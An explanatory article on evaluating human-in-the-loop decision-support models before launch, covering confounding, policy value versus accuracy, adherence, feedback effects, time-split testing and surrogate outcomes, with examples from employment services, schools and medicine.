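# Evaluating a human-in-the-loop decision-support model before launch

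## A model that recommends and a person who decides

A decision-support model is a computer model that scores cases or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. Developers often call this arrangement "human in the loop". Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, American courts use them to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, and schools use them to identify pupils who may drop out. The decision-maker is the person, such as a doctor, judge or teacher, who sees the recommendation and decides. An override is a decision that goes against the recommendation.

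The effect of a decision-support model depends on the person who decides as well as on the model, and results so far are mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts that pointed to weak or no effects.

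Developers can take years to find out after launch which kind of model they have. In January 2020, Switzerland began a trial of a model for placing refugees, and Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues published the results in September 2026 in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. So developers usually start with offline computational experiments, which use recorded or simulated cases and don't affect live decisions.

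### One case, from record to outcome

A hypothetical public employment service takes in 10,000 jobseekers a year. Its advisers decide whom to send on a training course, and they typically send 2,000 a year. The service counts a case as a success if the person has a job 12 months later. It has acquired a model that recommends whether to send each jobseeker.

One of the 10,000 is a 44-year-old man who has lost a warehouse job. The service records his age, qualifications, past earnings and months out of work. From this record the model computes a score, which here is his chance of having a job in 12 months with the course (55%) and without it (40%). A rule then turns the score into a recommendation. If the rule is to recommend the course when it adds at least 10 percentage points, the adviser sees "send" on the screen.

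The adviser still makes the decision. She has met the man and may override the recommendation because she knows something the record has no field for, such as a second interview on Thursday. If she sends him on the course, the action can still differ from the decision, because the course may be full or he may stop turning up after a week. The outcome, whether he has a job, is known only after another 12 months, during which a local factory may open or close.

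In 2005, Switzerland tested a system of this kind in 21 employment offices (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*). For each jobseeker, the software estimated the months of stable employment over the next 12 months under each available option. In the paper's example, the estimate was 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training, and 2.7 with a course in job search and personal skills. The screen showed the statistically best options in green and the worst in red, and the caseworker could choose any of them. A recommendation can also be to do nothing, as in this example.

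### Two possible outcomes, only one of them visible

Statisticians describe the adviser's problem in terms of two potential outcomes for each jobseeker. Y(sent) is his outcome if the adviser sends him on the course, and Y(not sent) is his outcome if she does not. Each equals 1 if he would have a job after 12 months and 0 if he would not. The effect of the course on him is Y(sent) − Y(not sent), which is 1 if he would have a job only with the course, 0 if the course makes no difference, and −1 if he would have a job only without it.

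The adviser either sends him on a course or does not, so the service observes only one of the two outcomes. The other, called the counterfactual outcome, is what would have happened if she had made the other decision. Better record-keeping cannot recover it, so any claim about what a course or a model achieves rests on a comparison between different people.

Such comparisons can mislead because of confounding, which arises when something influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose that 1,400 of the 2,000 jobseekers on last year's course had a job 12 months later, or 70%, against 3,600 of the other 8,000, or 45%. The course seems to add 25 percentage points. But the advisers tend to send people who strike them as keen, and keen people find work more easily. If 60% of those 2,000 would have found a job without the course, it added only 10 points, or 200 jobs, and the other 15 points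 reflect which people the advisers picked. An analyst could compare keen jobseekers with other keen ones if the record included a measure of keenness, but it usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues give this sort of example, a judge's or care worker's impression of someone's demeanour. They add that analysts cannot tell from the data alone whether such a hidden factor is at work, so they have to reason about it from knowledge of the setting.

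Randomisation deals with the problem. If a lottery picked the 2,000, both groups would have roughly equal proportions of keen and discouraged jobseekers, and of people with any other trait, recorded or not. About 48% of each group would find work without the course (the 3,600 plus the 1,200 who would have managed anyway, out of 10,000). Any gap between the groups larger than chance would produce must then come from the course. A lottery for course places measures only the effect of the course. To measure the effect of the model, an experimenter has to randomise who gets to use it. The Swiss trial randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions, while 137 colleagues in the same offices worked without them.

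### Accuracy, the model's own value, and the value of people using it

A policy is any rule or practice that turns cases into decisions. An adviser's habits are a policy, the model's rule is another, and an adviser working with the model is a third. The policy value is the average outcome if the policy decided every case. For the employment service, it is the sum of Y(sent) for everyone the policy sends and Y(not sent) for everyone else, divided by 10,000. The advisers working alone got 5,000 people into work, so their policy value is 50%.

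People who talk about how good a decision-support model is may have any of these in mind:

- Predictive accuracy: how closely the model's forecasts match what happened.
- The model's own policy value: the average outcome if decision-makers followed every recommendation.
- The joint policy value: the average outcome when people decide with the model's help, following some recommendations and overriding others.

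Suppose a new version of the employment model forecasts correctly for 80% of jobseekers, up from 70% for the old version. It also picks out 2,000 people whose chance of finding a job would rise by 30 percentage points if they took the course, compared with 10 points for the people the advisers would choose themselves. Following its recommendations exactly would yield 600 extra jobs instead of 200. But the advisers glance at the recommendations and send the same people they would have sent anyway, so the course still yields only 200 extra jobs.

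| How the service decides | Extra jobs from the course | In work after 12 months | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes on the course | 0 | 4,800 | 48% |
| Advisers without the model | 200 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Every recommendation followed | 600 | 5,400 | 54% |
| Advisers with the model, choices unchanged | 200 | 5,000 | 50% |

Accuracy has risen by 10 points and the model's own policy value is 4 points above the advisers', but the number of people with jobs has not increased.

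This is close to what happened in Switzerland in 2005. The caseworkers kept full discretion, and those with access to the predictions looked at them for only 37% of their jobseekers. Behncke and colleagues found that the assigned programme matched the software's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers whose caseworkers had access, and for 12% of those whose caseworkers did not (the researchers had computed predictions for that group too, without showing them to anyone). The low match in the control group shows that caseworkers had not already been making the same choices as the software. The trial found no clear effect on employment either. It is strong evidence that supplying predictions need not change decisions, but weak evidence about the quality of the predictions, because hardly anyone acted on them.

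*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that risk scores changed how judges in the United States sentenced defendants, but that judges departed from the associated recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac had to run a separate simulation to learn what strict adherence would have done.

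In the refugee trial, by contrast, staff mostly followed the recommendations. Placement officers had the final say over which canton (a Swiss region) each refugee case went to. For a random half of about 2,000 cases, they received a recommendation that an algorithm had optimised for employment. For the rest, they received one drawn to resemble the existing procedure, and they did not know which kind they were seeing. Cases in the algorithm's half were about 88 percentage points more likely to go to the canton it favoured. Over three years, the algorithm's recommendations raised the share of months in employment by 2.2 percentage points from a base of 22.3%. The 95% confidence interval, 0.05 to 4.33, is wide but excludes zero. The officers were probably more willing to follow recommendations because receiving them was already part of their routine, whereas the Swiss caseworkers in 2005 had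 to download theirs. Bansak and colleagues point out that every earlier published estimate of the method's benefits came from retrospective tests, which cannot fully account for how staff respond.

So the model's own policy value may be a poor guide to the value of the model and person together. The difference matters most where people's unaided decisions leave a lot of room for improvement, as may be the case in job placement. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024), a simulation of Swiss programmes for unemployed people, compared caseworkers' actual assignments with random ones. The caseworkers did marginally better than random assignment for one group of jobseekers and about the same for another. The algorithmic assignments yielded more months in employment, largely by sending most people to a single programme. This estimate assumes that everyone complied and the programme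 had room.

Greater accuracy also need not raise the model's own policy value, even before anyone acts on its recommendations. Some systems predict only Y(not sent), the risk of staying unemployed without help, and direct help to those at highest risk. Behncke and colleagues call this profiling, as opposed to targeting, which estimates the outcome under each programme. Profiling works well if the programme most helps the people at highest risk, but it may not. Liu and colleagues discuss an American scheme that used predicted time on unemployment benefit to decide who had to attend re-employment services. Researchers built a better predictor for it than other states had, then found that the predicted time was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. More accurate forecasts would therefore have done little to increase the benefit from the services. There can still be good reasons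 to put the worst-off first, but they are moral ones rather than reasons of efficiency.

Liu and colleagues note that even a weak predictor could, hypothetically, improve outcomes by making decisions more consistent or adding oversight. An adviser who follows the model except when she has information it lacks, such as the interview on Thursday, could also do better than the 54% in the table. Whether real advisers override the model in the right cases is an empirical question.

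In medicine, accuracy is often the only one of these that anyone has measured. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for judging healthcare models by standard accuracy scores, which may not translate into better outcomes for patients. Researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

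### The tests before launch

Between a good accuracy score and a live trial there is room for several cheaper tests. Developers usually run them in this order:

1. Replay, also called a backtest, applies the new model to past cases and gives an estimate of the model's own policy value.
2. Simulation of the human response adds assumptions about how often decision-makers will adopt the recommendations, and so gives a range for the joint policy value.
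3. Tests with decision-makers on past cases replace some of those assumptions with observed behaviour.
4. Silent running puts the model on live cases while hiding its output from decision-makers, which adds a check that the model works on today's cases and data.

Replay needs statistical estimators because the past cases contain only the outcomes of the decisions people made. Silent running uses live cases, so it is not strictly an offline experiment, but it also leaves every decision unchanged. The information it adds is often mundane. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, lists whether the required inputs arrive reliably and whether the number of alerts makes the system impractical to operate.

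The order is a convention, and some fields use a different one. In medicine, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, call for a stepwise path from mathematical performance to clinical usefulness. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out one such path for heart-rhythm drugs, with silent running before any study in which clinicians see the model's output. That order makes sense when clinicians first encounter the model while treating real patients. An employment service that can have its advisers try the model on last year's files has less reason to complete silent running first.

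## Why results after launch may not show what the model did

If the employment service skipped these tests and launched the model to see whether more people find work, it would need to measure the average outcome with the model in use minus what the average would have been over the same period without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) call this difference the deployment effect in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the model, so the service has to compare its results with something else, such as cases in which advisers overrode the model, offices that don't use it, or last year's figures. Any of these comparisons can mislead, and even a fair one may take years.

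### Selection

The easiest comparison is between cases where the adviser followed the recommendation and cases where she overrode it. Suppose the recommendations have no effect. Whatever the adviser does, 50% of jobseekers who are easy cases find work, and 30% of those who are hard cases do. Advisers mostly follow the model on easy cases and override it on hard ones.

| Adviser's response | Easy cases | Hard cases | Share who find work |
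|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48% |
| Overridden | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36% |

Jobseekers whose advisers followed the model do better by 12 percentage points, but the model caused none of this difference. Advisers followed the model more often in easier cases, so the comparison is confounded by how difficult each case was. Advisers often judge difficulty, like a jobseeker's keenness, from things they never write down.

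Comparing whole offices has the same weakness. The first offices to take up a new tool tend to have keen managers and spare time, and they might have improved without it. Selection can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the school districts using the state's dropout warnings tended to be poorer and to have below-average graduation rates. Comparing them with the other districts would have made the warnings look harmful.

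Comparing this year with last year avoids comparing staff who chose to use the model with staff who didn't, but other things change between years. Behncke and colleagues describe what happened when the American state of Georgia gave its employment staff a decision-support tool. Around the same time, a recession caused a surge in benefit claims, and a change of computer system slowed down simple tasks. The official who had championed the tool then left for another job. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the effects of all these changes to the tool.

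### Attribution

Even if the service is sure that the launch improved outcomes, it may not know which part of the launch did so. Advisers attended a training day, they now spend ten more minutes on each file because there is a new screen to read, and managers have started asking them to explain their decisions. Any of these changes could help jobseekers even if the recommendations were worthless. If the extra ten minutes caused the improvement, the service could have paid for that time without buying a model, and a better version of the model won't help.

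A randomised trial measures the effect of everything that one group received and the other didn't, so it doesn't by itself show what the model did. J-PAL's summary of the 2005 Swiss trial, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, reports that the caseworkers with access to the predictions also had a one-hour training session on the software. An hour of training probably changes little. The gain of 7 percentage points in graduation at Georgia State University is harder to interpret. That trial tested a whole advising protocol in which data played a part, so the gain is good evidence for the protocol but weaker evidence for the predictions.

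A tool's effects are even harder to isolate when it is introduced as part of a wider reform. New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017, when several states were trying to rely less on cash bail, and pretrial detention there fell sharply. Liu and colleagues warn that the successes of such tools are hard to separate from the effects of broader reforms by prosecutors.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving the comparison group everything except the model's advice. In the Swiss refugee trial, placement officers saw a recommendation for every case, so only the source of the recommendation differed between the groups.

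### Dilution

A model affects outcomes only through adherence, the share of cases in which the decision-maker adopts the recommendation after first leaning the other way.

Suppose the job market has weakened since the earlier example, and 42.8% of jobseekers find work when advisers decide alone. This is the overall rate if 64% of cases are easy and 36% are hard. If advisers followed every recommendation, 46.0% would find work, a gain of 3.2 points. If they adopt only 30% of the recommendations they first leaned against, and the adopted ones are typical of that group, the gain is 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96 points, and 43.76% find work.

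A gain that small is hard to tell from chance. Say the service runs a trial in which a lottery decides whether the adviser sees the model's recommendation for each jobseeker. The number of people it needs in each of the two groups, or arms, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a model with no effect would produce a "significant" difference in one trial in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a real gain of the stated size would produce a significant difference in four trials out of five. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual outcomes vary.

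With 30% adherence, p₁ is 0.428 and p₂ is 0.4376, so n = 7.84 × 0.491 ÷ 0.0096², or about 42,000 people per arm. The service takes in 10,000 people a year, so filling both arms would take more than eight years.

| Adherence | Gain (percentage points) | People needed per arm | Years of intake for both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | 3,780 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15,100 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 41,800 | 8.4 |
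| 10% | 0.32 | 375,000 | 75 |

The required sample grows so fast because the formula divides by the square of the gain. Cutting the gain to 30% of its original size multiplies the sample by 1 ÷ 0.3², or about 11. If the service assumed full adherence and recruited 3,780 people per arm, it would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the diluted gain. It would probably report that the model doesn't work, even though the model's advice was good and advisers were ignoring most of it.

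These figures are optimistic because the formula treats jobseekers' outcomes as independent. If the service randomises advisers instead of jobseekers, it needs more people, because each adviser's habits affect the outcomes of all her clients.

The Swiss trial of 2005 included 35,390 jobseekers. In this example, a trial of that size could reliably detect a gain of about 1.5 points, but not one of 0.96. However, adherence in the Swiss trial was so close to zero that no trial would have been big enough to detect a gain. According to J-PAL, the researchers believe that the caseworkers either trusted their own judgment more than the tool or feared that it would later restrict their freedom to decide.

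### Delay

If an adviser sends someone on a course in March, the service learns the outcome the following March. A trial that recruits for a year therefore takes two years to produce results. Meanwhile the developers retrain the model, some of the advisers leave, and the mix of people losing their jobs changes. Those results may apply to a model that the service has already replaced.

The advisers' own experience doesn't supply the missing information. Behncke and colleagues point out that caseworkers usually know whether a client left the register for a job, but often don't know what happened next. A client who becomes unemployed again may get a different caseworker or register at a different office.

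Schools wait even longer for outcomes. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it estimated the probability that each public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) would finish high school on time, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. After a pupil is scored in eighth grade, it takes more than four years to find out whether they graduate on time. When Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system using data up to 2021, they had graduation outcomes for only four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 pupils.

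The state trained a new model for each grade every year, so by the time the first of those cohorts graduated in 2018, four newer models had replaced the one that scored its pupils. The state also had to train each new model on old data, because training required pupils whose outcomes were known. It trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on pupils who had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier.

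The system ranked pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group. These figures don't show whether the labels helped anyone, because the high-risk pupils were already more likely to drop out. To find out, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's estimated probability of graduating, and labelled the pupil high risk if the result was below 0.785. A pupil at 0.784 is almost the same as one at 0.786, but only the first gets priority for counselling or tutoring. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label probably caused the jump.

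The estimated effect of moving a pupil from the moderate-risk to the high-risk label was a 4.8 percentage point increase in the chance of graduating on time (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a move from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the evidence is also compatible with no effect. The method uses only pupils very close to the cut-off, so the 4.8-point estimate rests on 1,888 of the 215,000 pupils. It also doesn't show how the label affected pupils with much lower scores, who may have needed the help most.

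Perdomo and colleagues also describe two earlier randomised trials of such systems, which produced results sooner because they measured different outcomes. One, in 73 schools across three Midwestern states, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions or low grades. The other followed 41 schools for two years and reached similar conclusions. Neither lasted long enough to follow a class of pupils through high school.

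In October 2023, Wisconsin's education department told school districts that it was pausing the system while it explored data tools that would meet schools' current needs (Wisconsin DPI, 2023). Eleven years after the launch, nobody had established whether the system raised graduation rates.

### Feedback

When people act on a prediction, they change the outcome that developers later use to judge it. If a warning prompts someone to prevent the predicted problem, it later looks like a false alarm. Perdomo and colleagues say that a pupil's high-risk label ought to be "a self-negating prophecy", because the pupil should get help and then graduate.

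Suppose the employment model flags 1,000 jobseekers as having a 70% risk of still being out of work after 12 months, and does not flag another 1,000, whose risk it puts at 40%. Both forecasts are correct for the service as it has always worked. Advisers put all the flagged people on an intensive programme, which cuts their risk to 45%. A year later, 450 of them are out of work instead of 700. Acting on the warning has helped 250 people into jobs, but the model appears to have overstated the risk by 25 percentage points.

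The model also seems worse at distinguishing people who have the outcome from those who don't. Developers often measure this ability, called discrimination, by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here the AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.53 because the flagged group now has the outcome only slightly more often than everyone else.

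A developer who watches only accuracy might respond by withdrawing the model. Retraining it on the new data could be just as bad, as Boeken and colleagues show with a simulation. Before launch, about half of the cases end badly. A model trained on those cases then warns staff about the riskiest ones, staff act on every warning, and the share of bad outcomes falls to about 1 in 33. The developers retrain the model on data from this period, in which high-risk cases rarely ended badly. The new model underestimates the risk, staff stop acting, and about half of the cases end badly again.

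A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who do.

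As an invented example, suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind. When all of them get radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Under the new rule, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, because radiotherapy had no effect on them, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and they now do much worse, so its AUC rises.

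| | Jobseekers | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Out of work after 12 months | Alive after 6 months |
| Rates before launch | 70% flagged, 40% unflagged | 60% slow-growing, 40% fast-growing |
| Rates after launch | 45% flagged, 40% unflagged | 60% slow-growing, 20% fast-growing |
| AUC | 0.65, then 0.53 | 0.60, then 0.71 |
| What happened to people | 250 more in work | 20 more dead within six months |

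The example is hypothetical, but doctors do ration treatment this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Their simulations produced harmful models of this kind without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it gives a 70% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated after launch, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for people whom the treatment didn't affect. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the old practice was to treat everyone or no one. People usually take stable accuracy after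 launch as good news, but in this setting stable calibration means that the model didn't help anyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly predictive performance.

Developers can try scoring the model on only the people who received no help, but that reintroduces selection bias. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens) discusses hospitals that try to prevent readmissions, for example by phoning patients after discharge. Hospitals often reserve such help for patients who score above a fixed number on a risk index, so there may be no untreated high-risk patients to test a new model on. A hospital could pause the calls for a while, but the team that makes them would be idle. It could instead choose at random which patients to call and score the model on the rest.

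### The case for starting with past cases

Offline experiments avoid some of these obstacles because the outcomes of past cases are already known. The employment service can look up what happened to everyone who came to it two years ago.

Offline evaluation can also compare many versions of the model on the same people. Testing 20 versions in a live trial, against advisers working alone, would take 21 groups of about 3,780 people each, or nearly eight years of intake, even if advisers followed every recommendation. Offline, the service can apply all 20 to last year's records, although the estimates are noisy, so the version that scores best tends to look better than it is. A bad version also harms nobody when tested offline, so no patient would have lost treatment if the cancer centre had tried its rule only that way.

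Perdomo and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort on the Wisconsin records. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils, one using everything known about each pupil and the other using only facts about the school and district, and tested both on 40,000 other pupils. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time for the first model and 68% for the second. Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so Perdomo and colleagues argue that the simpler model would have directed help just as effectively. They did not have to wait for any new pupils to graduate. But their conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups, which they could not confirm from the records.

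Past decisions are confounded too. Advisers chose whom to send on the course for reasons that they only partly recorded, so a model trained on the results can misjudge the course's effect. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke. The model predicts a five-year risk of 15% for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, but 11% if her entry is changed to say that she takes none. The drugs probably don't cause the difference. Doctors prescribe them to people who already have health problems, and the model doesn't include all of those problems.

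In another of their examples, researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. The algorithm predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had been treating those patients intensively. Sending them home would have ended the treatment that likely kept their risk low.

The objection is correct, and using more past cases doesn't resolve it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without a randomised launch, an analyst cannot identify the deployment effect from pre-launch records without further assumptions. Those assumptions are more plausible if the analyst adjusts for whatever the service did record, or concentrates on decisions that were close to arbitrary, as Perdomo and colleagues did at Wisconsin's cut-off. Randomising after launch removes the confounding, but the results are still delayed and diluted. Offline work avoids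 that delay, though its results are still confounded.

Some questions can't be answered from the records. The cancer centre had given radiotherapy to every patient, so even after replaying its rule on their files, it would have needed other evidence to learn what happens to patients with fast-growing tumours who don't get the treatment.

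## Outcomes that arrive late or measure the wrong thing

Offline tests need cases with known outcomes, and the most recent cases don't have them yet. If the employment service has records up to the end of December 2026, a jobseeker who registered in December 2025 has reached the 12-month mark, but one who registered in March 2026 hasn't. The 2025 intake is the latest in which everyone has reached that mark.

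If people register at a steady rate for t months and the outcome takes w months, the share of cases that have matured is (t − w) ÷ t. For the 24 months of registrations since January 2025 and a 12-month outcome, that is (24 − 12) ÷ 24, or half. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, does this calculation for a retailer that tests an email campaign and counts purchases within two weeks. At 2.8 weeks after enrolment starts, only two-sevenths of the customers enrolled so far have had their full two weeks. The matured cases are the earliest arrivals, so they represent the rest only if the mix of people and their prospects have stayed the same.

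### Splitting the records by date

To find out how a model launched in January 2025 would have performed, the service can build one as developers would have built it then and test it on the 2025 intake. In January 2025 the service knew 12-month outcomes only for people who had registered by the end of 2023, so the developers have to train on those people and leave out the 2024 intake.

Training on people who registered in 2024 and testing on those who registered in 2025 uses information from the future, even though the split looks properly ordered in time. Someone who registered in June 2024 had no 12-month outcome until June 2025. Suppose a factory opens in January 2025 and raises former warehouse workers' chance of having a job 12 months after registering from 40% to 60%. The service measures the 2024 intake's outcomes during 2025, when the factory is already hiring. A model trained on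 that intake correctly forecasts 60% for the warehouse workers of 2025, while a model trained on intakes up to 2023 forecasts 40%, which is 20 points too low. The first model looks much better in the test, but nobody could have built it in January 2025.

Splitting the records at random causes the same leak, because some training cases are then more recent than the test cases. Using a field that staff fill in or overwrite later, such as the reason a person left the register, causes it too. The developers need each record as it stood on the day of the decision.

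One test year may be unusual, so it helps to repeat the exercise:

| Launch date | Train on people who registered by | Test on people who registered in |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 (pretend) | December 2021 | 2023 |
| January 2024 (pretend) | December 2022 | 2024 |
| January 2025 (pretend) | December 2023 | 2025 |
| January 2027 (real) | December 2025 | 2027, with the last outcomes in December 2028 |

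The developers retrain the model on newer data before it launches in 2027, so the launched model differs from the one the service tested on the 2025 intake. The tests are evidence about the method of building the model, including its use of data that is at least a year old.

These outcomes also describe people who registered one to four years before the launch, and the mix of people may have changed since. In the earlier example, following every recommendation raised the share of people who found work by 4 percentage points compared with the advisers alone. Suppose the gain was 5 points for people from warehouses and factories, who made up three-quarters of the 2025 intake, and 1 point for office workers, who made up the rest. If office workers make up half of the 2027 intake, the gain falls to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points.

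The service can correct for this kind of drift before launch. It knows who registered in 2026, though not yet how they fared, so it can reweight the 2025 results to match the newer mix. Reweighting does not correct for a change in prospects among people of the same type, such as the one the factory caused. Chen's conditions for applying a model trained on an earlier group to a new one include a similar mix of people and a stable link between the model's inputs and the outcome. The service can check the mix straight away but has to wait for outcomes to check the link.

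### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

The service knows by the end of December 2026 whether people who registered up to September had a job after three months. An early measurement like this is a surrogate outcome when it is used in place of one that arrives late. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out economists' standard way of using several surrogates at once. The method needs an older group, whose early and late outcomes the analyst knows, and a newer group, some of whom received the treatment under test and whose late outcomes haven't arrived.

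1. In the older group, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and people's background characteristics. The prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst doesn't need to know who in this group received the treatment.
2. Calculate the index for each person in the newer group.
3. Compare the average index of the people who received the treatment with that of the people who didn't. The difference is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

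The method relies on three assumptions. Y is the late outcome, S the early measures and X the background characteristics. W is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others, and P is the group someone belongs to, older or newer. A ⊥ B | C means that for people with the same C, knowing B doesn't help predict A.

- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the newer group. Among people with the same background, treatment was as good as random.
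- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the newer group. For people with the same early results and background, it makes no difference to the forecast whether they received the treatment.
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same early results and background have the same late prospects in both groups.

The newer group must also contain no combinations of S and X that are missing from the older one.

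Suppose that in the older group, 80% of people with a job at 3 months have one at 12 months, and 30% of the others do. In spring 2026 the service offered a job-placement scheme by lottery. After 3 months, 44% of the people the scheme helped had a job, compared with 40% of the rest. The average index is 0.44 × 80% + 0.56 × 30% = 52% for the first group and 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 30% = 50% for the second. The 4-point gain at 3 months therefore predicts a 2-point gain at 12 months.

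But the scheme may have placed people in short-lived jobs. If only 50% of the extra jobs last, each adds 20 points, not 50, to a person's chance of having a job at 12 months. The gain is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, less than half of what was predicted. Surrogacy has failed, but the failure is hard to see because the difference in job retention is small. Among people with a job at 3 months, 77% of those in the scheme still have one at 12 months, compared with 80% of the others.

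The service couldn't have found the gap in its early data. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications when no record contains both the treatment and the late outcome. They recommend using several early measures, because a treatment may work through more than one channel. The service could add the type of contract, which would probably separate the short-lived jobs from the rest.

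In an offline test, the weakest assumption may be unconfoundedness, because most past decisions were advisers' choices rather than random assignments, and using a surrogate outcome doesn't correct for that.

### Surrogates against long-run results

The best way to test a surrogate is to hide the late results of an old experiment and try to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. They built a surrogate index from 13,725 people at three other sites and applied it to early results from Riverside, where the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years.

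| Quarters of early data | Early employment gain, taken at face value | Gain predicted by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the raw early gain was nearly double that result. With only one quarter, as with a 3-month measure, the index missed most of the effect. Athey and colleagues knew six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results.

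The comparability assumption also failed its statistical test, unsurprisingly, since Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites put more weight on training. The index still did well because the violation was small, about 1 point for six quarters of data. Dropping the surrogacy assumption entirely, however, leaves the same six quarters compatible with any effect between a fall of 18.6 points and a rise of 12.4.

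A second job-training experiment gave a worse result. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) used data from Job Corps, an American programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme raised the share of weeks in work in the fourth year by 2.87 percentage points, but an index built from employment and earnings in the second and third years predicted a rise of only 0.80 points. For weekly earnings, the true gain was $15.30 and the prediction was $7.05. Differences between the older and newer groups couldn't explain these errors, because Hung and Chen had created both groups by randomly splitting a single experiment.

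Their explanation is that training keeps people out of work for a while. Young people with low early earnings usually go on to earn little, partly because of differences in ability that the data don't record. Trainees had low early earnings because they were in class, but the index didn't distinguish them from other low earners. Hung and Chen's own method uses extra background variables as indirect measures of the unrecorded differences. It predicted 3.50 points, which is closer, but with a standard error of 1.96.

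The employment service's model recommends a training course, so the 3-month employment figure could be misleading. Someone who is still on the course at 3 months doesn't have a job, so a model that picks the right people for it could lower the 3-month figure and raise the 12-month figure.

Online companies have tested surrogates more often than anyone else, because their long-term outcomes arrive within months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with those from 63 days across 200 randomised experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time. But among the tests with a significant gain at 63 days, the 14-day index identified only 79% on one count and 65% on another. These two figures are more useful to someone looking for improvements, because overall agreement can be high when most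 changes have no clear effect at either date.

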